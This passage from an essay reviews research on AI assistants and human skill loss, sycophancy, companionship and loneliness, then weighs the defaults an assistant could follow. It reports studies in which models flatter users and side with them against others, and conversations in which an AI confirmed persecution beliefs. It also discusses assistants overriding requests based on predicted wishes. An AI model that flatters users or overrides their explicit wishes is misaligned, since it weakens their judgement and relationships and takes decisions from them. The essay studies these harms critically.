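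The link remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. But they compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups of doctors, and other things may have changed between autumn and winter. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from such systems over time.

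Even if the Polish doctors did lose skill, their patients may have gained overall, because these systems tend to raise detection rates while in use. The loss would matter when the AI was unavailable, or when a doctor had to notice something it had missed.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, attracted far more attention with less evidence. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays over four months with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. They found weaker connectivity between brain regions in the ChatGPT group and warned of "cognitive debt". Only 18 people came back for a final session, in which ChatGPT users wrote without help and unaided writers got ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues count it among the studies with small samples. People's brains probably work less hard when a machine does much of the writing, so weaker connectivity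 during the task does not show that they had lost an ability.

### An assistant that takes the user's side

AI can also affect how people judge their own conduct. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models thousands of accounts of things people had done or were thinking of doing. The models endorsed the action 49% more often than human advisers did. The accounts included 2,000 online forum posts whose readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer on these 51% of the time.

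Cheng and colleagues had 800 Americans discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic model and the others to one that did not simply endorse what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who used the sycophantic model felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies more highly and trusted it more.

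In two further experiments, 1,605 people read replies to invented quarrels. The effects were larger, and they did not depend on whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or on whether people thought a human had written it. A cooler tone or a reminder that the adviser is a machine would therefore probably not solve the problem. One possible reason for the effect, from a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and said less about how that person might see things.

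Suppose the grieving man complains that his sister has not called him since the funeral. A sycophantic assistant might agree that she should call first. He would feel better that evening but be less likely to call her. However, the experiments measured what people said they would do after one conversation, so some participants may have apologized later anyway.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The conversations were about unwise things the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could do harm.

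By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral AI, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though they spent just as much time with others. How they compared other people with the AI seems to have changed. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. The sycophantic group was also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family.

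The difference in satisfaction is small, and satisfaction was only an exploratory measure. The three styles of AI did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being. But feeling understood by the AI was the only reaction to the conversations that grew over the three weeks, even though the AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

People can't easily avoid this by choosing a better assistant. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

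Both papers used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may flatter less. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) drew on a million conversations from March and April 2026. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from it that puts the sycophancy rate at 9% for conversations in which people asked for guidance. The rate was 25% when they asked about relationships and 38% when they asked about spirituality. Anthropic also reports that one new model was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic was measuring its own product with its own automatic classifier. Its results suggest that training can reduce sycophancy, and that sycophancy is more common than average in conversations about relationships, where Cheng and colleagues found it can do harm.

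### Warmth, loneliness and attachment

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test of companion-style AI in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming to have feelings or showing a personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in steps to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

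In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions more. But people with warm versions grew more attached. They felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with cold versions did, and by the end of the month they were about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with cold versions, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but a very small benefit.

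Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists also see in addiction. About 23% of participants showed it. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, there was one more for every 11. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth.

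Conversation topics also mattered. People who discussed their personal lives and feelings ended the month in worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics. The difference was tiny (0.06 standard deviations), but most people would have predicted the opposite.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study by MIT and OpenAI that randomly assigned 981 adults to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open conversations. Participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average. Both loneliness and time with other people fell very slightly over the month, but everyone used a chatbot, so the changes may have had other causes. The differences between the assigned groups were also small. For example, people who used either voice were less lonely than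 those who used text by only 0.03 or 0.04 points on a four-point scale.

The study's better-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may well talk to a chatbot more. The finding gives a developer a reason to check on heavy users, but it does not show that cutting their use would make them less lonely.

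A newer trial gives a clearer answer about loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers assigned 296 first-term university students to text another first-year student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal each day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. The lead researcher, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people also need the chance to care for someone else.

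Students did feel less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, which may explain why earlier studies were more hopeful. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) ran for a week and measured loneliness straight after each chat. Loneliness was lower than in the comparison group on four of the seven days. Folk, who worked on the student trial, told 404 Media that chatbots could be "social junk food". A chat can make someone feel less lonely for an hour without making them any less lonely by the end of the fortnight.

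AI advice may also affect how willing people are to confide in one another. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI had a memory of earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in, and a third's had no personal information. All three groups felt closer to the AI as the week went on. The memory group and the group whose AI had no personal information also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The questionnaire group did not show the same decline with friends and experts.

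Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that an AI working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so is harder to use as a substitute for a friend. This is a guess. The study also had no group without AI, so dwelling on relationship problems for five days without AI might have had the same effect. They also cite Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people followed an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation, but that this did not improve their well-being.

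Evidence about people who already use companion chatbots is harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed these users twice and argues that lasting AI companionship lowers well-being by reducing contact with people. But among those who kept using the chatbots, heavier use at the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being at the second.

AI made for therapy has better results. In a 2025 trial, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, much more than among people who waited. The waiting list offered no attention, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from Therabot's methods and how much from having something to turn to every day. Staff also monitored Therabot's messages.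 These results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues, who tested general-purpose AI on ordinary adults, many of whom had little distress to relieve. A tool designed to treat depression may help a clinically depressed person a good deal, but that is no reason to expect a friendly chatbot to make the grieving man happier.

### How often real conversations weaken judgement

Experimenters choose the topics and often the AI's style, so their trials cannot show how common these problems are. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were much more common when people discussed relationships or how to live.

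In some of these conversations, the AI confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on someone it knew only from the user's account. It also wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged. If the grieving man sent his sister a letter like that, she would be reading the AI's account of his feelings, and he might never have worked out for himself what he felt.

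A rate below one in a thousand is reassuring for any single user, but a million conversations could still include several hundred severe cases. The rate also rose over the period studied. Users rated these conversations more highly than other conversations, so training a model on those ratings could make the problem worse, as could rewarding the replies that Cheng's participants preferred.

The figure measures potential harm. A researcher who reads a transcript can see a user accept bad advice, but can't see whether the user followed it or what a friend said the next day. The figure may also miss harm that builds up over many harmless-looking conversations.

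### Help that builds ability

The learning trials most clearly support designing AI help so that people attempt the work before seeing the answer. Kestin's tutor encouraged this. GPT Tutor gave hints, and its users avoided most of the loss that GPT Base caused. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who asked for hints did about as well afterwards as people who never had AI.

It matters whether hints are the default or an option. GPT Tutor's users got hints whether or not they wanted them. Liu's participants could ask for hints or answers, and more than twice as many asked mainly for answers as for hints. A study mode that students have to switch on will probably help those who need it least. Liu and colleagues doubt that such features go far enough, because the temptation to ask for the answer remains.

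Feedback may work best when people have to apply it to something specific they did. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students practised with a simulated client for five weeks, and researchers randomly varied what the students did after each practice. AI feedback with reflection on single remarks raised the students' ratings of how useful the practice was by 1.29 points on a seven-point scale. The same feedback with reflection on the whole session made almost no difference. The learning ratings cover only 91 practices, and nobody measured whether the students became better at therapy, so the idea is worth testing but not established.

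A person can also supervise the AI. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, in which human tutors approved or edited an AI's replies before pupils saw them. It reports that this trial and another that built AI into live tutoring improved pupils' results. Supervision costs more than leaving pupils alone with a chatbot, but it gives them a human tutor who can notice that they have stopped trying.

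Any assistant that claims to teach should sometimes let people work without it. The songwriter could write one song a month on her own and compare it with the previous month's. If only the songs she writes with the AI are improving, she is not becoming a better writer.

When someone wants personal advice, thinking about the other people involved is the equivalent of trying first. An assistant could ask the grieving man how the months since the funeral may have looked to his sister, and tell him if his account seems one-sided. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest it can do this without acting like a friend, since people grew to like the more formal versions of the AI.

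Not everyone who asks for help wants to learn. A man who needs a letter to the gas company will be annoyed if an assistant makes him draft it himself. Retaining an ability matters when people may have to manage without the AI, need the skill to catch its mistakes, or value doing the thing themselves, as critics of mental offloading stress. The songwriter who told the assistant that her songs are weak could want better songs or want to write better, and the trials give the assistant a good reason to ask which.

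### What a few weeks cannot show

Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after taking the AI away, so we don't know whether the loss would disappear after an afternoon of ordinary work or grow with daily use. The Polish study covered months, but it had no randomized comparison. Nobody has yet shown in a long randomized trial that AI makes adults lose an ability they already had.

Beginners may face a greater risk than experts. The Polish doctors trained before they had AI and could presumably go back to practising without it. A trainee who has always had AI might never learn to manage without it, which some medical researchers call "never-skilling". Measuring this would require comparing people who trained with and without AI over several years, and by then the AI would have changed. Most of the models in these trials are already out of date. A better model helps people produce better work,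 but there is no reason to expect them to learn more if it still does the work for them.

In most trials of mood and attachment, researchers pay adults to talk to a chatbot for a few minutes a day. These trials provide little evidence about children, or about someone who talks to an AI companion for hours every night because he has nobody else. The student trial has a similar limit, since university students have many chances to meet people. Elizabeth Dunn, its senior author, thinks AI companions might help people who are more isolated, such as some elderly adults.

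Small effects over a few weeks are also hard to project forward. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, sycophancy lowered satisfaction with other people by 0.19 points in three weeks. At that rate, the loss would exceed three points on a seven-point scale after a year. That is hard to believe, so the effect probably levels off, but nobody knows whether that takes a month or several years.

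## Which default an AI should follow

Companies replace their models long before a ten-year trial of one could finish, so developers have to choose how an assistant behaves without knowing the effects of years of use. Most people get the default, which is what the assistant does when neither the user nor the developer has said otherwise. Many people never open the settings, and someone who doesn't know that an assistant favors one approach has no reason to look for a way to change it.

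Suppose the man who lost his brother asks an assistant to write to his sister and decline her Christmas invitation. He gives no reason. He said he missed her in a conversation last month, which the assistant can still look up.

### Five ways to answer him

The simplest default is to do what is asked, so the assistant writes the message. The man knows his sister, and the assistant has only one remark he made about her to go on. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a concern about power: if OpenAI's models set out to benefit humanity on their own initiative, the company would in effect be settling moral questions for everyone. The main problem with this default is that people ask only for what has occurred to them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the people who mainly took answers from the AI did worse at fractions without it. An assistant that only follows requests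 has no reason to mention that risk.

An assistant that informs without steering would write the same message, but it would first mention something he may have overlooked, such as his remark last month. In February 2025, OpenAI compared its models to a human assistant of high integrity, who helps people make their own best decisions and avoids steering them with an agenda. This approach is attractive because it gives the man more to think about and he loses nothing. But an assistant can't mention everything, and what it selects can steer him. It could push him towards going by reminding him that he misses his sister, or away from it by reminding him that she has not rung since the funeral. Facts also do little for some problems, such as smoking, because most smokers already know what it does.

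A more cautious developer might limit the assistant to restoring health. It would watch for signs of depression, suggest a doctor if it saw any, and otherwise write the message. Nearly everyone wants to be well, so the developer would rarely have to impose a disputed idea of the good life. Habermas would accept presuming that people consent to such help. But this default gives healthy people nothing beyond what they ask for, although most people who want to live better are healthy. It may also let the assistant intervene too freely with people who are ill, such as the depressed man who wanted only a soup recipe.

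An assistant that actively promotes flourishing would encourage the man to go, and might offer to help him plan what to say. Laukkonen and colleagues make the best case for this default by comparing AI safety with psychology. For most of the twentieth century psychologists concentrated on illness, and they could not learn from their measures of illness what a good life was. Developers who train a model only to avoid harm may likewise produce one that is safe but not very useful. Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest that a model given something good to aim at might flatter or distract people less, faults that developers now tend to fix one at a time. This is a guess, based partly on research in which building up patients' strengths eased their symptoms, but it is worth testing. The obvious danger is that the developer is wrong about this man. His sister may drink at Christmas and say cruel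 things, which would give him good reason to stay at home.

The most ambitious default is to act on what the man would want if he were wiser. The assistant might predict that he will regret refusing, and so write a message that leaves the question open. People sometimes send messages they later wish a friend had stopped. However, people who are wiser in different ways may want different things, as with the songwriter. Even when they would agree, if the man complains that this isn't the message he asked for, an assistant that trusts its prediction can attribute the complaint to his not being wise yet. Coherent extrapolated volition has the same weakness on a much larger scale.

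| Default | Who decides | If the designers are wrong about the good life | How reversible errors are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what is asked | The user | It matters little, because their view hardly enters | The user can ask for something else, but may not easily regain a lost skill |
| Inform without steering | The user, partly on facts the assistant picks | They draw attention to the wrong facts | Usually easy to reverse, since the user can check a fact or ignore it |
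| Restore health only | The user, except where doctors would see an illness | The damage stays mostly within medicine | Mixed, since a delay may do no harm or may let an illness get worse |
| Promote flourishing actively | The designers, unless the user has chosen the aim | The assistant pushes every user towards the same mistake | Often hard, because small pushes add up to habits and friendships |
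| Act on what a wiser user would want | The assistant's prediction | The mistake is inside the prediction, where users cannot argue with it | Hardest, because users may never find out what the assistant overrode |

Philosophers have argued about well-being for more than two thousand years without agreeing, so a developer should give considerable weight to the chance that its own view is wrong. That favours the two defaults at the top. They are also easy to combine, since an assistant can mention a fact and then do exactly what the person asked.

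### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where instructions give no guidance. Under the new version's five values, models should stay faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open about what they do, support human agency, and act with care.

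OpenAI defines the last two values, human agency and care, more narrowly than a promise to help people flourish. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model supports human agency when it leaves people better able to work things out, make their own choices and carry them through. It shows care by considering the situation of anyone its work affects, respecting social and professional norms, and working reliably. A model could do all of this without having a view on what would make the grieving man's life go well.

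The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to the choice of default. OpenAI rejects a model that follows instructions only literally or chases immediate approval, because it will fail in situations its users did not foresee. It also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that replaces the person's judgement with the model's. OpenAI says its model should consider how someone might respond to facts they have missed or to a chance to think again. If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this. But it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

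This comes close to combining the first two defaults, and it explicitly rules out the fifth. OpenAI's new rules on memory take a similar approach. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, reports that GPT should not use remembered information merely because it is available, and should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. So GPT could ask the grieving man about his remark last month, but it should not change his message because of that remark or tell his sister what he said in private. In OpenAI's own example, a woman once told GPT that she was pregnant, and GPT must not reveal this in a later note to her colleagues.

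Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI has dropped earlier instructions to be kind, be curious and love humanity, which it classed as style guidance. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. The second complaint seems more serious here. It is easy to agree that GPT should query an angry email, but much harder to say whether it should query a polite refusal of a Christmas invitation or the songwriter's tenth request for a finished song.

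Anthropic gives its assistant more room to act on its own view of what is good for someone. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a document that describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, which the company also uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. The company does not want Claude to hold people's attention the way some apps do, and it wants them to return to Claude only for the reasons they would return to a friend who is good for them.

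Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can write it for them. That changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude is not in their interest. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether they have other people to turn to. Anthropic also lists flattery and encouraging isolation among the things people have long recognised as bad for one another, and it describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

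The test about reliance works well for code. It works less well when the help changes what a person will endorse, and in those cases it is better to ask before helping. Much also depends on the word "infer". Claude presumably made this kind of inference, unasked, when it told Littlejohn that his trouble with time management was really anxiety.

Mowshowitz sees a contrast between OpenAI's principles for action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. In most conversations the contrast may not matter. A model that followed either company's document would write the Christmas message, though it might first ask the man whether he was sure. But the documents make different mistakes more likely. Claude may give people unwanted advice about their lives, while GPT may keep supplying finished songs to someone who is losing the ability to write them. Both companies concede that their models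 do not always behave as the documents describe.

Laukkonen and colleagues would go further than either company. They want AI to support flourishing actively, but in a "user-authored" way, with people and communities choosing the aim. They deny that an assistant must therefore treat every preference as equally good. An assistant that nags a man about his drinking applies his own standard if he asked it to, but the company's standard if the company has it nag him because its staff disapprove of drinking.

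The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Laukkonen and colleagues cite, suggested in 1972 that rational people might agree in advance to some interference, much as they buy insurance, because they know they are sometimes weak or foolish. This is a good reason to offer active help as an option, but not to make it the default, because a default applies to people who have not agreed to anything.

### Can a default be neutral?

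Supporters of nudges answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that some influence is unavoidable. A school cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the counter, and pupils will eat more of whatever is there, so the manager may as well put the fruit there. By the same reasoning, if every default influences people, an AI developer may as well pick one that does them good.

The first half of this argument is right. Doing what people ask and restoring health each assume some standard for a good life, and some people rank even human agency low. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI write in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment". But a nun who has taken a vow of obedience does not want to maximize her power to choose, and neither does a man who gladly lets his wife manage the family's money. Staying silent also has effects, because if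 the assistant writes the Christmas message without comment, the man who asked for it may spend the day alone when one question would have changed his mind.

Critics of paternalism can accept all this and still reject the conclusion. A town planner cannot build a road without affecting which shops people visit, but that doesn't entitle her to route it past the shops she thinks they ought to visit. Similarly, John Rawls thought governments could not be neutral in their effects but could avoid aiming to favour one idea of the good life over another. A developer can do the same by choosing a default for reasons that a hedonist, a monk and an ambitious lawyer could all accept. For example, the developer could choose a default because it leaves the decision with the user, but not because it will make the user more sociable.

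John Stuart Mill objected on more practical grounds that people usually know their own circumstances better than any outsider and care more about how their lives go. Behavioural economists reply that people make predictable mistakes, and the evidence about AI supports this, since many people prefer an assistant that flatters them. But such mistakes are mainly a reason to give people better information and more time. They are a reason to let a company decide for people only if the company is less likely to be mistaken or less likely to profit from the mistake.

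The objection would go too far if it ruled out all unrequested advice. A friend who asks "are you sure you don't want to go?" and then posts the letter is not being paternalistic, because she has given the man something to consider and left the choice to him. Steering becomes paternalistic when it bypasses his judgement. An assistant could do this without lying, for example by mentioning only the facts that favour going, raising the subject again every evening, or writing a warmer letter than he asked for.

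An AI's best default therefore seems to be doing what the person asks, mentioning what they would probably want to know, and promoting their flourishing more actively only if they have chosen that. This default sometimes puts people's own judgement ahead of their comfort or health, so it is not neutral. But people with very different ideas of a good life could accept it, and anyone who wants more active help can ask for it. It needs exceptions for people in immediate danger and for children, who cannot yet authorise or refuse help as an adult can.

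### What a written default leaves open

A developer can publish a sensible default and still release an assistant that departs from it. Suppose training has left an assistant slightly too biased toward promotions. When a woman asks whether to take a better-paid job in another city, she gets a balanced answer, but the paragraph about taking the job is a little more enthusiastic than the rest. She can't detect the bias from one conversation, and the company hasn't documented it because no one there chose it.

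OpenAI's rules deal with part of this problem. KIberblick reports that GPT should give complete and accurate answers when users ask how it used their context, and that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. Newsroom America adds that users can ask for a particular perspective, but GPT should not adopt one based on a guess about what they want to hear. These rules help with what an assistant remembers about a person, but much less with a bias from training, because even an honest assistant cannot report a bias it has not detected.

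Published rules at least let outsiders compare what a company promised with what its model does. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note that there is little independent guidance on how to write such rules, in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. So each company largely decides for itself how much to disclose about its idea of a good life.

Even a harmless bias could make people more alike. If an assistant suggests journalling, morning walks and honest conversations to everyone who feels stuck, each suggestion may be good, but the world may still become duller. People also learn from seeing others try different ways of living, and they would have fewer examples to learn from. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI now wants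 GPT's style to follow people's preferences. But an assistant can joke with one user and be formal with another while giving both the same advice.

*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes a more thorough solution. Each person would have a model meant to emulate their own values and preferences, amplifying rather than replacing them, so advice would differ from person to person. But a close copy of someone's values will also copy their blind spots. The grieving man's model might support his view that his sister should call first. A personal model would need some way to tell him things he would rather not hear, and to keep up as he changes.

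Laukkonen and colleagues prefer many centres of oversight, with communities adapting an assistant to their own ideas of flourishing. That would preserve differences between communities, but it could increase the pressure on people within them. For example, a religious village might have its assistant gently encourage everyone to stay, including a nineteen-year-old who wants to study biology in the city and did not choose the village's idea of flourishing. A person's request should therefore override a community's default, just as it should override a company's.

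Companies that sell assistants usually gain when people use them more, which complicates the choice between defaults. "Do what is asked" suits these companies because it lets them supply whatever people keep coming back for and call it respect. But active promotion of flourishing can suit them too. A company could sincerely believe that its assistant makes people wiser and happier, and conclude that people should talk to it every day. The motive is easiest to spot in cases where a person would be better off closing the app. For example, if the assistant encourages the man to ring his sister, he may spend less time using it.

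Altman and Brockman argue that competition between companies gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Competition probably makes it easier to leave an assistant that lectures people, but it protects them much less against one that flatters them, because customers who like flattery will reward the company that provides it. Companies would do more to reduce flattery if they paid their product teams for something other than the time users spend in conversation.

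### When to offer a suggestion nobody asked for

An assistant that mentions what people would want to know still has to guess what that is. The following rule is an illustration of how it might decide, and the numbers in it are invented. The assistant makes an unasked suggestion only if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the person would welcome the suggestion, *B* is the benefit to them if they do, and *C* is the cost to them if they don't. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of a welcome that justifies speaking:

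*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The grieving man has a voicemail from his brother that makes him sad whenever he comes across it. The assistant could suggest moving it to a folder where he won't find it by accident, or deleting it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that he would welcome either suggestion, and that either would then be worth 10 points to him because his evenings would be calmer.

He loses 2 points to irritation, or to the trouble of moving the message back, if he dislikes the idea of the folder, but 200 points if he deletes the voicemail and regrets it, because there is no other copy. If there is a one-in-four chance that he would take the advice to delete it and later regret it, the expected loss from an unwelcome suggestion is 200 ÷ 4 = 50 points, ignoring the irritation.

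| Suggestion | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Chance of a welcome needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the voicemail to a folder | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | More than 17% | Suggest it |
| Delete the voicemail | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | More than 83% | Say nothing |

The assistant can suggest the folder even if he will probably say no. It should suggest deletion only if it is very sure he would agree, and it rarely will be. Since the folder gives him the same calmer evenings, the assistant has no reason to bring up deletion at all.

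The rule is also more forgiving of bad guesses about reversible changes. Suppose the assistant overestimates the chance that he would welcome deletion, putting it at 90% when it is really 60%. By the assistant's estimate, the suggestion passes easily, with an expected gain of 9 points against an expected loss of 5. The true figures are a gain of 6 and a loss of 20, so he can expect to lose 14 points overall. The same error about the folder does no harm, because 60% is still far above the chance that suggestion needs to pass. A developer who doubts the assistant's estimates could forbid it to propose irreversible changes unless the person raises them first.

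Used carelessly, the rule would make an assistant annoying. It can probably think of thirty suggestions that each have a 40% chance of pleasing someone, but thirty in one evening would be far too many, even if they were good. So the harm assigned to an unwelcome suggestion should rise with each one made. Suppose the first suggestion does 2 points of harm if it is unwelcome, the second 4, the third 6 and the fourth 8. The expected harms are then 1.2, 2.4, 3.6 and 4.8 points. The expected benefit is 4 points each time, so the assistant should stop after three. It should also drop a suggestion that has been refused. If he turns down the folder and the chance that he would welcome hearing about it again falls to 10%, mentioning it again has an expected benefit of 1 point and an expected harm of 1.8.

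The formula doesn't specify how to measure benefit, so the developer's idea of a good life could still influence *B*. For example, an assistant that gives friendship 50 points and solitude none will encourage everyone to socialize, even people who prefer to be alone. An assistant should estimate benefits in the person's own terms as far as it can, and leave out anything the company stands to gain. A suggestion should count as "welcome" if the person would say so now, if they knew what it was likely to do. If being glad afterwards were enough, an assistant could pass the test by changing what the person likes.

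The assistant can often avoid the calculation by asking, "Do you want just the message, or would it help to talk about Christmas first?" The man can answer in about two seconds, and his answer is better evidence than any estimate of *p*.

### A billion users

If every assistant had the same small bias, and it changed what 1% of a billion users did, ten million people would act differently. A 1% effect is too small for anyone to notice in their own life or among their friends.

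Human advisers influence many people too, but their biases partly cancel out. Suppose a thousand advisers had a million clients each, and each adviser moved 1% of their clients in one direction, with equal chances of it being towards marriage or away from it. Ten million people would be moved in total, but the two groups would nearly balance, so the net shift would typically be only a few hundred thousand. If the same people used one assistant, or several that share a bias, all ten million would move the same way. A shift that large is enough to change what other people regard as normal, and so to influence people who have never used the assistant.

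Scale multiplies the benefits of a suggestion as well as its harms, so it is not a reason for an AI to stay silent. The folder suggestion has an expected gain of 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 points for each person in the man's position, and it is better for a million such people to hear it than for one. If a question about Christmas would help 1% of a billion users, an assistant that never asks it leaves ten million people worse off than they could have been, and the developer who chose that default is still responsible for the effect on them.

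The more people an assistant advises, the more important it is to find out whether its advice is good before everyone hears it. If an assistant encourages people to leave unhappy jobs, ten million do, and nine in ten are glad, a million people have given up a job they now want back. A friend who gave the same advice to a few people would probably never see anyone regret it. A developer could first test the advice on a hundred thousand consenting users and ask the thousand or so who quit how they are doing. Retraining the assistant after a full release would protect only the people who had not yet quit.

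## Four requests worked through, and how to test an assistant

A default that sounds sensible can still produce poor answers for particular people. One way to check a default is to ask the same six questions about several requests. What does the person want, and how would it be measured? Is the aim treatment or enhancement? What does the evidence show? Could the person undo the change? Would they still be the one directing it? Should the assistant suggest anything the person didn't ask for?

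### A rested student asks about modafinil

A twenty-year-old medical student who sleeps well has exams in three weeks and asks whether modafinil would help. She wants higher marks, so her exam results are the obvious measure. She presumably also wants to remember the material when she has patients, and the drug could help with one and not the other.

She is healthy and rested, so she is asking about enhancement. That would change if she kept falling asleep in lectures, which can be a sign of an illness that modafinil treats. She has little reason to expect the drug to help her, because its average benefit on laboratory tests is tiny and the trial that measured exam grades used a different drug.

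The effects of one pill wear off, although she may lose a night's sleep if she takes it too late in the day. The drug could still have lasting consequences because, according to its labelling, it makes hormonal contraceptives less reliable, even for a month after the last dose. Her authorship is not in doubt, since she is an adult choosing for herself and still has to do the studying. The assistant should mention contraception without waiting for her to ask, because the warning takes a few seconds to read and could spare her an unwanted pregnancy. It has no such reason to speculate about why she is so anxious to do well.

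A good reply would be "If you're already sleeping well, modafinil probably won't make a noticeable difference to your marks. It can also keep you awake at night and make hormonal contraception less reliable, so I'd check with a doctor or pharmacist first. I could set you a timed practice paper if that would help."

A bad answer would be "Lots of top students swear by modafinil, and you deserve every advantage. Start this week so you're used to it by the exams." This treats users' enthusiasm as evidence and recommends weeks of use, though most of the trials tested single doses.

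A transhumanist and a bioconservative could both accept the good reply, because the drug does so little. They would disagree about a safe pill that doubled how much she remembered. The transhumanist would see no more reason to refuse it than to refuse a better teacher, and would add that her patients would benefit too. The bioconservative would worry that her classmates would have to take it to keep up, and that she would start to see her memory as equipment to upgrade.

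### A widower asks to stop feeling sad

A man whose wife died three weeks ago tells an assistant that he wants to stop feeling sad. Few widowers would choose to be indifferent to a wife's death, even though judging their lives by pleasure alone would favor ending the sadness as soon as possible. He may want to sleep through the night, or to get through a meeting without crying, so the assistant has to ask what he means.

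The widower's grief after three weeks is not an illness, so a drug to remove it would be an enhancement. Finding out whether he is in danger is more urgent. If he has stopped eating or is thinking about suicide, he needs help from other people quickly. The antidepressant trials in people without depression give little reason to expect that the drugs would help him, and they did not include new widowers. The chatbot trials suggest that talking to an AI might ease a bad evening without making him any less lonely.

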